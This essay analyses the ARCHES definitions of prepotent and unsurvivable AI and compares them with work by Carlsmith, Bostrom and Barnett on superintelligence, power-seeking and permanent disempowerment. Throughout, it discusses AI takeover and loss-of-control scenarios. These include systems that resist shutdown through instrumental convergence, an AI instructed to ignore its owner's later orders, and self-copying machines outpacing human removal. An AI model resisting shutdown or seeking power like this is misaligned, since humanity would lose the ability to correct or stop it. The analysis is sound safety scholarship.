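ARCHES mostly uses a different name for unsurvivable AI, "misaligned prepotent AI" or MPAI. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave well by the values of some person or group. It is difficult to say what it would mean for AI to be aligned with all of humanity, so Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned only if humanity would not survive it. Strangely, an unstoppable AI that kept people alive in permanent misery would not count as misaligned under this definition. When the interviewer from the Future of Life Institute raised this problem, Critch said it was why he preferred the word "unsurvivable". He disliked the value judgement hidden in "misaligned", but some readers of a draft had preferred it.

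The definition of unsurvivable AI doesn't settle whether system A brings about unsurvivable conditions if it builds system B, and B makes the Earth uninhabitable. Critch and Krueger raise this in a footnote and don't answer it, but they point out that anyone who claims scientifically that a system will *not* bring about unsurvivable conditions has to settle on a definition first. Otherwise, a company could call system A safe merely because B would be the system that made the Earth uninhabitable.

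A prepotent AI can be extinctive without being unsurvivable. Suppose an unstoppable network of machines looks after everybody so well that people gradually stop having children. The air is clean and there is plenty to eat. People cannot turn the machines off, but they could decide to have children again while anyone is still young enough, and they never do. Humanity dies out, even though it could have survived in these conditions.

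If people could instead turn the machines off at any time, but never did and died out, the AI would still have led humanity to extinction, but it would fail the unstoppability condition. So if "extinctive" covers every AI that leads people to an extinction they could have avoided, some extinctive AI is not prepotent. Critch and Krueger place extinctive AI within prepotent AI, which implies that they apply the word only to prepotent systems.

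ARCHES does not pursue the category much further because of a suspicion that prepotent AI would be unsurvivable by default, since humans need such specific conditions to live. If so, there would be little left in between. ARCHES suggests that readers who care about the distinction take "human extinction" to mean involuntary extinction at some points in the paper. The reason for not pursuing the category concerns only prepotent AI, so it does not apply to the machines that people could have turned off.

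### Three deployment events and what people can still do

The categories also give an order of events. Critch and Krueger define a deployment event for each of transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI, and each can be either a release or a change in a technology already in use. If T stands for the date of each event, then:

T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(unsurvivable)

Every prepotent AI is also transformative, so prepotent AI can't arrive before transformative AI. The two could arrive at the same time, and prepotent AI might never arrive at all.

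Imagine a network of automated companies that begins to remake the world economy in 2040. People can no longer stop it after 2050, and from 2085 onwards they cannot survive what it is doing. (Critch used the year 2085 in a similar example.)

After 2040 a very large change is coming, but people may still be able to stop or undo it. They could close some of the companies, ban them from certain industries, or shut everything down if they come to regret the change. This isn't certain, because a technology that is prepotent from the start is also transformative, and in that case the first event already removes those options.

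By 2050 nobody can stop or reverse the transformation, but people might still be able to channel it, for instance by getting the companies to keep their waste out of rivers or leave farmland alone. Even this weak power could determine whether the third event ever happens. It would also have to last, because Critch and Krueger allow for a prepotent system that is survivable when deployed but becomes unsurvivable later.

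In 2085, humanity loses its last chance to prevent its extinction. People might still live for decades after that, perhaps comfortably at first, and some might not believe that anything irreversible had happened. An extinctive AI that isn't also unsurvivable has no such date, because people still have a chance to survive but never take it.

### How a system already in use can move inward

A deployed system can move from one category into the next because it becomes more powerful or because people become less able to deal with it. These two reasons correspond to the two sides of the definition.

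A system may gain power through an upgrade, but also without its owners doing anything. Critch and Krueger imagine a group that runs a powerful AI system for managing machine learning projects online. The system is not prepotent because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Then a second group releases an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system learns about it and acquires the missing ability. Each group could truthfully say that what it had released was not prepotent on its own.

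People can lose the ability to stop a technology, even if it doesn't change, by coming to depend on it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch used electricity as an example. He thought humans could probably give it up if everyone decided to today, but that it would be very difficult. He called this sort of entanglement a major way for AI to become prepotent. In a machine economy, people would instead lose bargaining power because automated firms no longer needed them as workers or customers, and so would have no reason to respond if people withheld their labour or money.

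An AI system may also become prepotent because humanity gets weaker. ARCHES includes the possibility that a conflict between humans destroys resources or the ability to coordinate, while AI systems carry on as before. It also describes a slower decline, in which machines do nearly all the work and people lose the physical and mental abilities needed to manage what earlier generations built. Suppose that shutting down a worldwide network of automated mines would take the cooperation of forty governments. The network is not prepotent while those governments exist and can talk to each other. If a war leaves only five of them functioning, the network could become prepotent without any change to its software or the number of mines.

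The last step, from prepotent to unsurvivable, can also happen this way. People might rely on greenhouses and water treatment plants to survive an altered climate, and then lose those facilities in a war.

Prepotence is relative to humanity, so finding out whether an AI system is prepotent also means finding out what people could still do about it. A developer who examines only the system will miss any changes on the human side, and these may make the answer out of date a few years later.

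### Four test cases

The definitions are fairly clear in the cases Critch and Krueger had in mind. Four hypothetical cases show how the definitions apply elsewhere, and two of these pose problems for them.

| Case | Transformative? | Impact condition | Unstoppability condition | Prepotent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that remakes the world and has a working off switch | Yes | Can be met | Not met | No |
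| Malware that nobody can remove and that does little harm | No | Not met | Met | No |
| An AI-made pathogen that kills everyone and barely changes the planet | Yes | Depends on the reading | Met | Depends on the reading |
| A permanent political upheaval that leaves the physical habitat alone | Yes | Depends on the reading | Met | Depends on the reading |

#### A system with an off switch

Suppose an AI system redirects rivers and rebuilds most of the world's cities within a decade, changing the Earth as much as everything people had done to it before. The system meets the impact condition, but it is not prepotent because its operators can switch it off whenever they like.

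A system that is not prepotent may still do permanent damage. The unstoppability condition requires that people can neither stop nor reverse the transformation, so a system is not prepotent if they can do either. For example, if operators can stop a system from building new dams but can't bring back a species that lived in a flooded valley, the system is not prepotent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, by contrast, ask whether a change is practically irreversible, and the loss of the valley might well qualify.

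#### Malware that nobody can remove

A self-copying program could get into nearly every computer in the world, survive every attempt to delete it, and do nothing except make the computers slightly slower. People acting together could in principle scrap every computer and start again, so the example has to assume that the program really is unstoppable. Even then, it would be neither prepotent nor transformative, because its effect would be too minor.

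The case is more worrying if the program later changes and its effects grow. They might come to match those of the industrial revolution, which would make the program transformative, and then everything humanity has done to the Earth, which would make it prepotent. But the program would have been unstoppable all along, so people could never watch a great transformation begin and still stop it. It would therefore make sense to worry about a technology that nobody can remove, even well before it has done anything dramatic.

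#### A pathogen that kills everyone

Suppose an AI system designs and releases a pathogen that kills every human but hardly affects forests, oceans and other animals. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND Corporation scientist argues that AI could not easily cause human extinction, so this example is more useful as a test of the definition than as a forecast.

The system is clearly unsurvivable. Critch and Krueger say that any unsurvivable AI system is "automatically prepotent", so it should meet the impact condition. But it doesn't seem to if impact is measured by physical changes to the planet. Humanity has cleared land on every inhabited continent and changed the composition of the atmosphere, and the pathogen makes no comparable changes. On this reading, the AI is unsurvivable but not prepotent, so unsurvivable AI is not a subset of prepotent AI.

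There are two ways to defend it. One is to say that a habitat is always a habitat for someone. The Earth would go from a place where billions of people can live to a place where nobody can, and for humans there could hardly be a larger change. The other is to count what happens after people are gone. Farmland would grow wild and cities would fall down, and undoing much of humanity's transformation of the Earth might be about as significant as the transformation was. This second defence is weaker, because the undoing would take a very long time and would never be complete, since extinct species would not come back.

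The examples of unsurvivable change in ARCHES are mostly physical changes to the planet, such as a lack of oxygen or liquid water, the wrong temperature or too much radiation. They don't cover an AI system that kills everyone without altering the planet. The simplest fix would be to stipulate that a system meets the impact condition if it makes human survival impossible. Without a rule like this, someone could test such a system for prepotence by its likely effects on land, air and water, and conclude that it isn't prepotent.

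It also matters who made and released the pathogen. If people design it with the help of AI and release it themselves, it belongs with the hazardous technologies, such as AI-assisted nuclear and chemical weapons, that Critch and Krueger expressly left out of their research agenda. If the AI system makes and releases it by itself, the deaths seem much more like an effect of deploying the AI. The phrase "bring about" is too vague to sort the many cases in between.

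#### An upheaval that leaves the habitat alone

Finally, suppose Critch's AI politician governs every country and nobody can remove it. People have lost all say in how they live, but the fields and cities look the same as before.

This is very probably transformative AI. Karnofsky expressly allowed for surveillance technology that drives a large enough transition. The AI Alignment Forum's reference page *Transformative AI* describes the term by effects on human well-being through things like the global economy, state power and international security. AI could have these effects without changing the landscape.

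Whether the AI is prepotent depends on what "the state of humanity's habitat" includes. If it means only the physical Earth, even a drastic change of government would not alter it. If it also includes the institutions people live under, the AI might meet the impact condition as soon as it took power. There is some support for the wider reading. The agricultural and industrial revolutions, which Critch and Krueger use as examples of humanity's impact, changed societies as well as land, and in the Future of Life Institute interview Critch spoke of "a major global change in how things are done". Critch and Krueger also include social acumen among the three abilities, but this is weaker support. They say it could enable prepotence by giving AI control of nations' resources, and the AI might meet the impact condition only through what it then did with those resources.

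On the narrow reading, an AI system could govern the world permanently without being prepotent, as long as it never changed the planet very much. If it would eventually use its power to remake the Earth, it would count as prepotent from the day it began governing, because the definition covers everything its deployment would lead to. The people living under it might be unable to tell which kind of system it was, and they could not remove it in either case.

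## What it means that humanity cannot stop a technology

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define three levels of transformative AI, and at each level the AI could cause practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. For AI to be prepotent, Critch and Krueger require that no group of people could stop or reverse the transformation it causes, which sounds almost the same. If it is the same, then any transformative technology with a large enough impact is prepotent, and the two terms differ only in the size of impact they require.

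Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider the effects of electricity practically irreversible because trying to eliminate it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, by disrupting such things as health care and international trade. But few people would say that the power grid has escaped human control. So either electricity is unstoppable in a sense that shouldn't worry anyone, or the definitions of transformative AI and prepotent AI differ.

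### Irreversible change and unstoppable technology

Stopping a technology is different from undoing what it has done. In a 2015 paper on the disposal of radioactive waste, Bergen calls a technology reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its undesirable results. A technology is irreversible if people can't do one of these, but unstoppable only if they can't do either. Every unstoppable technology is therefore irreversible, but the converse is false. For example, people could still stop building the dams that wiped out a species, even though they can't bring the species back.

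Irreversibility is also easy to find under a loose definition. The legal scholar Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time only runs one way. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a literature review, found no explicit definition in 74.7% of the articles that made substantive use of the terms. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are more careful and, following Verbruggen, require an irreversible change to have long-lasting effects, to be impossible or extremely costly to revoke, and to create, destroy or impair something with no functional equivalent.

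The words "or extremely costly" are a second difference from the unstoppability condition, and they explain why electricity counts as an irreversible change. Engineers know how to switch off a power station, but so many people would die if they switched off all of them that the change is irreversible.

The definitions also treat people's motives differently. On a natural reading, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as practically irreversible if nobody who wants to undo it is able to. Critch and Krueger instead assume that everyone in the group agrees to stop the technology. A change can therefore be practically irreversible just because the people who could reverse it don't want to, but their unwillingness alone could never make a technology prepotent.

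### Three readings of "cannot stop"

When people say that "we can't stop" a technology, they may mean that stopping it would be physically impossible even if everyone agreed to try. They may mean that stopping it would be possible but would have ruinous consequences. Or they may mean that people could stop it with consequences they could bear, but won't because they can't agree to do it. Three familiar technologies illustrate the differences between these meanings.

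| Technology | Impossible even if everyone agreed? | Possible only at a ruinous cost? | Blocked by failure to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No | Yes | No, because almost nobody wants to stop using it |
| Fossil fuels | No | Yes if people stopped at once, much less so over decades | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes |

Everyone could stop burning fossil fuels tomorrow, but many people would then freeze or starve. Replacing the fuels gradually is much cheaper, so the cost of stopping depends on how much time people allow themselves. There is also a failure to agree. Critch and Krueger mention carbon emissions as a case in which separate countries follow their own economic incentives despite the danger of the combined result. (The carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for a long time after the burning ended, so people could stop this technology much more easily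 than they could reverse its effects.)

Very little in daily life depends on nuclear warheads, and technicians know how to take them apart. Governments keep them largely because they don't trust each other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider nuclear weapons locked in for another reason, which is that the world now knows how to use them and warfare will never be the same. Even if every warhead were dismantled, people could build new ones as long as anyone remembered how. This is why arms-control negotiators speak of making disarmament irreversible, although *Approaching irreversibility in global nuclear politics* reports that they have often meant different and sometimes conflicting things by it. The surviving knowledge matters less for the unstoppability condition, because nobody would use it if everyone really agreed never to build another warhead.

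### Why the definition means the first

The clause about unanimous agreement rules out the third reading, because a failure to agree can't make a technology unstoppable if everyone is assumed to agree. The clause doesn't mention the consequences of stopping, but Critch and Krueger ask whether people would have the *ability* to stop the transformation, and people who could stop it only with terrible consequences are still able to stop it. Electricity is therefore not unstoppable in their sense, which matches Critch's own view.

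This strict reading is preferable because a looser one could cover technology that people are able to turn off. Giving up modern industry would be ruinously expensive, and industry accounts for a large part of what humanity has done to the Earth. If ruinous expense were enough, a network of automated factories might count as prepotent once people needed it as much as they need today's industry, even if every factory manager could turn it off. The word would then describe a condition people have long lived in, and researchers would need another one for machines that nobody can turn off.

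The strict reading is hard to apply when stopping the AI would do extreme harm. Vermeer's (2025) RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers ways to counter a dangerous AI that had spread around the world, including a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a shutdown of the global internet. If such a pulse would stop the AI but also destroy so much of the power grid that most people died, the AI would not be prepotent under the strict reading, because humanity would still have had the ability to stop it. But if the only way to stop the AI killed everyone, it would be perverse to call it stoppable, since Critch and Krueger's subject is human survival. A sensible rule would count an action as stopping the AI only if some people could live through it.

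#### What this reading leaves out

A serious disadvantage of the strict reading is that it excludes failures to cooperate, which are one of the most common reasons people don't stop something harmful. Suppose two countries are racing to deploy a dangerous system. Each would gladly stop if the other did, but neither trusts the other, so both carry on. For the people who live there, the result is much the same as if nobody could stop the system. But under the strict reading, the system is not prepotent as long as an agreement could still stop it.

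A definition of "cannot stop" that sets aside political disagreement is defensible because disagreements can end, for example when a government changes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI development, and classifies each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Five of them concern political feasibility. Barnett considers three of these reversible, including the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept international verification, and the other two difficult to reverse. The five he considers almost impossible to reverse all concern the technology. They include continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models, which can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded them.

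Even some of the technical obstacles are partly a matter of trust. Barnett argues that deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because a state might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but it is easy to copy and needs only a few chips to run. This matters when governments distrust each other, but if every human suddenly agreed to stop the technology, everyone with a copy would delete it and nobody would need proof. The only copies left would be those that people had lost track of or that ran without human help.

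So a technology can be far beyond the control of actual governments even though Critch and Krueger's imaginary, unanimous humanity could still stop it. Barnett's question is more useful to a government deciding what to do this year, while Critch and Krueger's identifies the point after which no government, treaty or change of mind could help.

### A dictatorship that runs on AI

Suppose a dictator has an AI system that watches every citizen, commands the police and the army, and rebuilds the planet to his taste. The system changes the Earth enough to easily meet the impact condition. Nobody else can stop it, but the dictator has a working off switch.

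The system is not prepotent, because one person counts as a group and this person could stop it. That may seem absurd to the citizens, who are as powerless as they would be if the machine ruled by itself, but Critch and Krueger define prepotence *relative to humanity*. The system is, however, prepotent relative to the citizens, meaning that no group made up only of citizens could stop it. This describes the citizens' situation, but it also matters to them that the system is not prepotent relative to humanity, because it means there is still a person they might persuade, frighten, overthrow or outlive.

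Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition gives a different answer. The citizens have a motive to reverse the change, but only the dictator has the resources and he has no motive to use them, so the change may well be practically irreversible. They mention that AI surveillance could lead to "robust authoritarianism", and think that whether surveillance permanently changes a government's power to suppress dissent depends more on politics than on technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) supports their emphasis on politics. It compares AI systems under different kinds of government and concludes that the features that enable authoritarianism, such as centralised data and gaps in oversight, don't necessarily depend on the AI being accurate or advanced. A dictator could therefore use AI to make his rule very hard to end long before any AI system could disobey him.

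The case changes if the dictator gives up his ability to shut the system down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime could keep its AI workforce permanently loyal by saving a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing the workforce with fresh copies of it. If the model is loyal to the dictator, he can order it to shut down. But he might worry about a coup or a soft-hearted heir, and have it made loyal to the regime's founding principles instead, with instructions to ignore any later order that conflicts with them. If nobody else can stop it either, it becomes prepotent once those instructions take effect. He may never find out, because he may never give an order that it would refuse. A system that obeys only the dictator could also become prepotent when he dies.

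Dictators might also have less control over their AI systems than they expect. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because their harshest methods can't frighten a nonhuman agent into confessing or complying. Some apparent dictatorships of this kind might then really be prepotent systems with a human figurehead. But the argument doesn't establish this, because a machine that can't be frightened, such as a bulldozer, may still be possible to shut down. Whether a dictator can stop his system depends on how it is built and who controls the hardware.

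### People who need the machine

A system can also become prepotent without changing, because people grow weaker or come to depend on it. The three readings distinguish coming to depend on a machine from losing the ability to do without it, although the two usually happen together.

Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its water supply. In the first year, the engineers could go back to running the pumps within an hour. Twenty years later the city is three times the size, and going back would leave some districts without clean water for weeks. That might be disastrous, but the engineers could still do it. After fifty years, the last person who knew where all the valves were has died, and the only complete plans are in the system's files. People may then be unable to take over. One city's water supply is much too small to meet the impact condition, but the same could happen with a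 much larger system.

Critch's view that AI could become prepotent through entanglement needs a qualification if "cannot stop" is read strictly. Depending on a system makes stopping it more harmful, but the system becomes unstoppable only if that dependence also destroys people's ability to stop it. People might lose the necessary skills, or they might start a shutdown and be unable to complete it. For example, if a government switched off the system that distributed its country's food, the government might fall within a week, and its successor would switch the system back on.

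Most ordinary dependence on an AI system does not make it unstoppable. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes decision-makers who know they should take a system offline but are unwilling to. They may need the revenue, essential services may rely on the system, or powerful investors may object. Some have staked so much of their reputation on the project that they can't see the problem clearly. In all these cases somebody could still shut the system down, so it would not be prepotent.

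#### Can people relearn what they have forgotten?

There is some evidence that people lose skills when they hand work to AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite a study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI to help with colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When the AI was taken away, their rate of detecting adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) was 21% lower than before. Park, Kim and Han, who are electrical engineers, built a mathematical model to work out where this might lead. Let H be human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D the share of the work that people delegate:

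dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which requires practice and so stops if people delegate everything. Learning is also faster when people already have some skill to build on, and the small number ε, set at 0.01, allows for learning from scratch. The second part is forgetting. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

If people delegate all their work, their skill, H, falls towards zero. Park and colleagues conclude that this loss is nearly irreversible. They argue that even removing the AI completely would not restore the skill, because recovery takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε = 0.01.

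Their own equation is more optimistic. If people have lost all their skill (H = 0) and then do everything themselves (D = 0), one can solve it for the time they need to regain half of full capability:

t = ln(102) / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α

A recovery time of 4.6/α is less than a twentieth of 100/α. People learn very slowly at first, but a little skill soon makes it easier to acquire more. Park and colleagues estimated α at 0.013 by fitting the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries. If α is a yearly rate, recovery would take about 350 years, but average exam scores are a poor guide to how quickly a society could train water engineers in an emergency. The model gives a plausible account of how dependence can turn into inability, but it is weak evidence that the inability would last.

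### A model of machines and people

A simpler model shows how prepotence depends on both sides. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose some machines copy themselves, so that their number doubles every 10 days, and that people can find and destroy at most 1,000 a day. If N is the number of machines and k the number people can remove each day, then:

dN/dt = rN − k, with r = ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.069 per day

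The number of machines falls only if people remove them faster than they copy themselves (k > rN). The two rates are equal at N = k/r, which is 1,000 / 0.069, or about 14,400 machines. Above that number, the machines keep multiplying even if people destroy a thousand a day.

If there are 100 machines at the start and nobody interferes, they reach the turning point after 10 × log₂(144), or about 72, days. The outcome depends heavily on when people begin to interfere.

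| People begin on day | Machines on that day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6,400 | People destroy them all in a little over 8 days |
| 70 | 12,800 | People destroy them all in about a month |
| 72 | 14,700 | The number of machines keeps growing |

Waiting ten days increases the time needed to stop the machines from a week to a month, and waiting two more days makes stopping them impossible. On day 72 there are still only 14,700 machines in the world, perhaps enough to fill a few warehouses, and most people might never have seen one. But if the machines would go on to cover the Earth, they are already prepotent, because the impact condition is about the deployment's eventual effects.

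A technology can also become unstoppable without changing, if people become less able to stop it. Suppose there are 10,000 machines, which people could eliminate by removing 1,000 a day. If a war reduces this to 600 a day, the turning point drops to about 8,700 machines, so the same 10,000 are now unstoppable.

People can also delay the turning point. Doubling their capacity to 2,000 a day delays it by only ten days, because the machines also double in ten days. Slowing the machines' growth helps more. If the machines took 20 days to double, the turning point would come on about day 163 instead of day 72.

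The model can also include disagreement. Suppose humanity could remove 1,000 machines a day if everyone cooperated, but half the countries refuse to take part and the others quarrel about who should pay, so people remove only 250. That effort is bound to fail if it begins after about day 52. But a united humanity could still win until there are 14,400 machines, so under the unanimity clause the machines are not prepotent before then. If people never agree, the machines will eventually pass 14,400, and agreement will no longer help. The machines will then count as prepotent, even though they reached that number because people failed to cooperate.

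The model leaves out a lot. For example, people would probably not keep removing exactly 1,000 machines a day, since they could convert car factories to make whatever destroys the machines. If the number they could remove each day doubled every 8 days, they would eventually eliminate the machines, whatever the starting numbers, provided they survived that long.

Whether people can stop a technology may also depend on whether they know about it. Suppose the machines multiply unseen in an abandoned mine until day 80. On day 60, people had the equipment to stop them, but nobody knew there was anything to stop. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include knowledge among the things a group needs, so they would probably say that people couldn't have stopped the machines that day. Critch and Krueger suppose that people agree the transformation should be stopped, which seems to presuppose that people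 know about it, but they don't discuss a case like this. It would be reasonable to treat machines that are sure to stay hidden until day 80 as prepotent from the day of their release, because there was never a time when anyone could both know about them and stop them.

### Should prepotence come in degrees?

Critch and Krueger define AI as either prepotent or not, though they occasionally write of "near-prepotent" AI without explaining how near it has to be. One could instead use a scale, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) does for loss of control. The playbook, published by Apollo Research, sorts incidents by severity and by how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. Its middle category, "bounded" loss of control, covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.

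The removal model shows the problem with relying on a scale. There are only 15% more machines on day 72 than on day 70, so any smooth measure of their power would give the two days similar scores. Yet people can get rid of the machines if they begin on day 70 but not if they begin on day 72. A yes-or-no definition marks this difference, which a score of 96 out of 100 might not show.

Nobody would know exactly where the turning point was. Barnett thinks it may be difficult or impossible to tell when governments reach a point of no return, and therefore recommends a conservative approach. In the model, suppose experts knew only that humanity could remove between 500 and 1,000 machines a day. The turning point would then lie between about 7,200 and 14,400 machines, and the number of machines would grow through that range between day 62 and day 72. During those ten days, no expert could say whether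 the machines were prepotent. One could usefully call AI "near-prepotent" when the evidence leaves this question open, and treat it with nearly as much caution as prepotent AI.

The cost of stopping comes in degrees, unlike the ability to stop. Bergen gives the example of an underground store for radioactive waste. Workers can remove the waste fairly easily at first, but removal becomes harder and more costly as they seal the packages in place, fill in the tunnels and finally close the store, possibly a century after the first waste arrived. Before that closure, there is no obvious day on which people lose the choice to remove it. Someone who cares about ruinous costs should therefore track the cost itself rather than wait for a threshold.

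Systems also differ in how many people would have to cooperate to stop them. A single engineer might be able to stop one system, while stopping another would take forty governments working together, and stopping a third would take almost everyone on Earth. None of these is prepotent, but people are much less likely to stop the third because so many people rarely agree. Considering how many people are needed accounts for some of what the unanimity clause leaves out. It also matters who they are, because in the dictatorship the one person who could stop the system alone doesn't want to.

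## How prepotence differs from superintelligence, decisive strategic advantage and loss of control

An AI system can be much more intelligent than any human without being prepotent, and a prepotent system can be quite stupid. People who write about dangerous AI also use the terms "decisive strategic advantage", "disempowerment" and "loss of control". One system might fit all of these descriptions, but none of them means the same as "prepotent".

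### Superintelligence is an ability

In 1998 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Critch and Krueger quote this version. Bostrom's 2014 version doesn't mention particular fields. Both versions describe only how well the system thinks, not what people could do about it.

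Whether a system is prepotent depends on what would happen if someone deployed it. A superintelligence locked in a laboratory is therefore already prepotent if nobody could stop it once it was out. A superintelligence that stops whenever its operators tell it to, and would still do so after its release, is not prepotent. Even if it were redesigning the whole of the world's industry, one person could end the transformation by telling it to stop.

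The blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a response to Critch's 2020 interview, raises the question of whether a superintelligence that isn't prepotent is a meaningful idea. It is, because an obedient superintelligence involves no contradiction, though it may be very hard to build. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but that is a prediction about such systems, not part of the definition of superintelligence.

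In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He makes this comparison in response to the claim, sometimes made, that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith adds that whether an AI system gains power depends on the opposition it meets as well as on its abilities. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, people may have other AI systems to help them resist it.

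A system can be prepotent without being superintelligent. Critch and Krueger's self-copying machines would be prepotent if they overran the Earth too quickly for people to respond, even if they had no other abilities.

### Why Critch and Krueger don't start from superintelligence

Critch and Krueger accept that the idea of superintelligence helps show that AI could in principle cause human extinction. A superintelligence seems physically possible and could plausibly threaten human survival. But they avoid relying on the idea, partly because it includes more abilities than a dangerous system would need. Someone watching for a system with general wisdom might pay too little attention to one that was only very good at copying itself.

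They also object to an assumption behind Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that a few intermediate goals are useful for reaching almost any final goal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for more computers. Staying switched on would help too, since it can't prove anything after a shutdown. A system with a harmless goal might therefore collect resources and resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

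This reasoning works for something like a rational agent, which has goals and chooses actions that serve them. It helps less in judging whether people could stop a thousand rival automated companies that have no common goal. Critch and Krueger thought it unnecessary to assume rational agency and wanted concepts that apply in both cases.

Later writers have also dropped the requirement that a dangerous system be better than people at everything. Carlsmith requires only that it outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Bales and his co-authors think "supercapability" would be a more suitable word than "superintelligence", and describe two ways AI could gain power without it. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of merely capable systems could become powerful by cooperating. People might also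 hand over power voluntarily, for instance if armies let AI control their drones.

### Does a system need to plan to be unstoppable?

The assumption about agents is harder to give up. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread or to avoid the clean-up. A capable agent with a conflicting goal would try to do both, and it might anticipate people's actions. He concedes that pathogens and computer viruses are closer comparisons, but they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. If an AI system doesn't seek power, the harm it can do is limited by the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

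This is a good reply to Critch and Krueger, especially since their definition assumes that everyone agrees to stop the system. Suppose automated factories are spreading across a continent by following a fixed rule. People could destroy one, see what went wrong and try a better method on the next. The factories would never adapt to what people had learned. A system that could plan might have hidden spare parts before the first attack.

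Being good at many things would also help. Carlsmith lists about a dozen factors that matter when an AI system seeks power, including secrecy, money, computing resources, human labour and control of automated infrastructure. A system that could use only one of these would have a weakness that people could look for. For example, a brilliant persuader that knew nothing about computer security might lose everything to a competent hacker.

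But planning can't be necessary for prepotence. In the simple model of machines that double every ten days, the machines have no plans, and people who start removing them two days too late still lose. People could also become unable to stop a machine because they had forgotten how to manage without it. Carlsmith's argument does show that a system with no plans would need some other advantage, such as great speed or a humanity that had become weak. Critch and Krueger have the better case for leaving agency out of the definition, although Carlsmith is more convincing about which systems would be hardest to stop.

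The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Carlsmith defines planning broadly. To count as planning, a system must use a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives, or do something close enough that people could predict its behaviour in the same way. It needn't have one fixed goal or maximise anything. He also allows that many interacting systems might together make up a planner, even if none of them plans by itself. The thousand automated companies could be an example.

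Bales and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether the most powerful AI systems will all have goals. Carlsmith expects planning to be so useful that people will probably want systems that do it, and he thinks training could also produce it unintentionally. Eric Drexler, who proposed comprehensive AI services, argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Some argue that a sufficiently advanced system would have to act like a goal-driven agent to avoid being manipulated. Critics, including Bales, reply that the link between avoiding manipulation and having such goals is less straightforward than that.

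### Decisive strategic advantage is a position

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean technological and other advantages great enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The actor could be a government, a company or an AI system. Carlsmith mentions such an advantage as an extreme example of what competitors in an AI race might hope to gain by being first.

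Suppose a government has an AI system that designs weapons capable of disarming every other country, and the government decides never to use them. The government has a decisive strategic advantage because it could dominate the world. But the AI isn't prepotent, because it hasn't transformed the world, wouldn't do so under that government, and shuts down on command. Even if the government did conquer the world, the AI wouldn't be prepotent, because it could still be shut down.

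The thousand automated companies could be prepotent without any of them having a decisive strategic advantage. Together they might remake the Earth in a way that people couldn't stop, while competing so fiercely that none of them could dominate the rest. Carlsmith again compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who don't have any more say in what happens to them because no single person or institution rules the world.

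Even a lone prepotent system might not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Machines that blindly cover the land with copies of themselves could be impossible to stop but unable to make anyone obey them.

Someone worried only about decisive strategic advantage would look for a project pulling far ahead of its rivals. That would be sensible if the danger came from a single ruler, but a close race between many companies could look reassuring until people lost the ability to stop what the companies were doing together.

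### Permanent disempowerment is an outcome

Carlsmith's central concern is that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. By "power" he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents achieve many kinds of goals, so the disempowered would have lost most of their ability to get what they want. He reaches this outcome by a chain of claims about the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

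- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't, and are attractive enough for people to deploy (40%).
- Some of these systems do seek power after deployment, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
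- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

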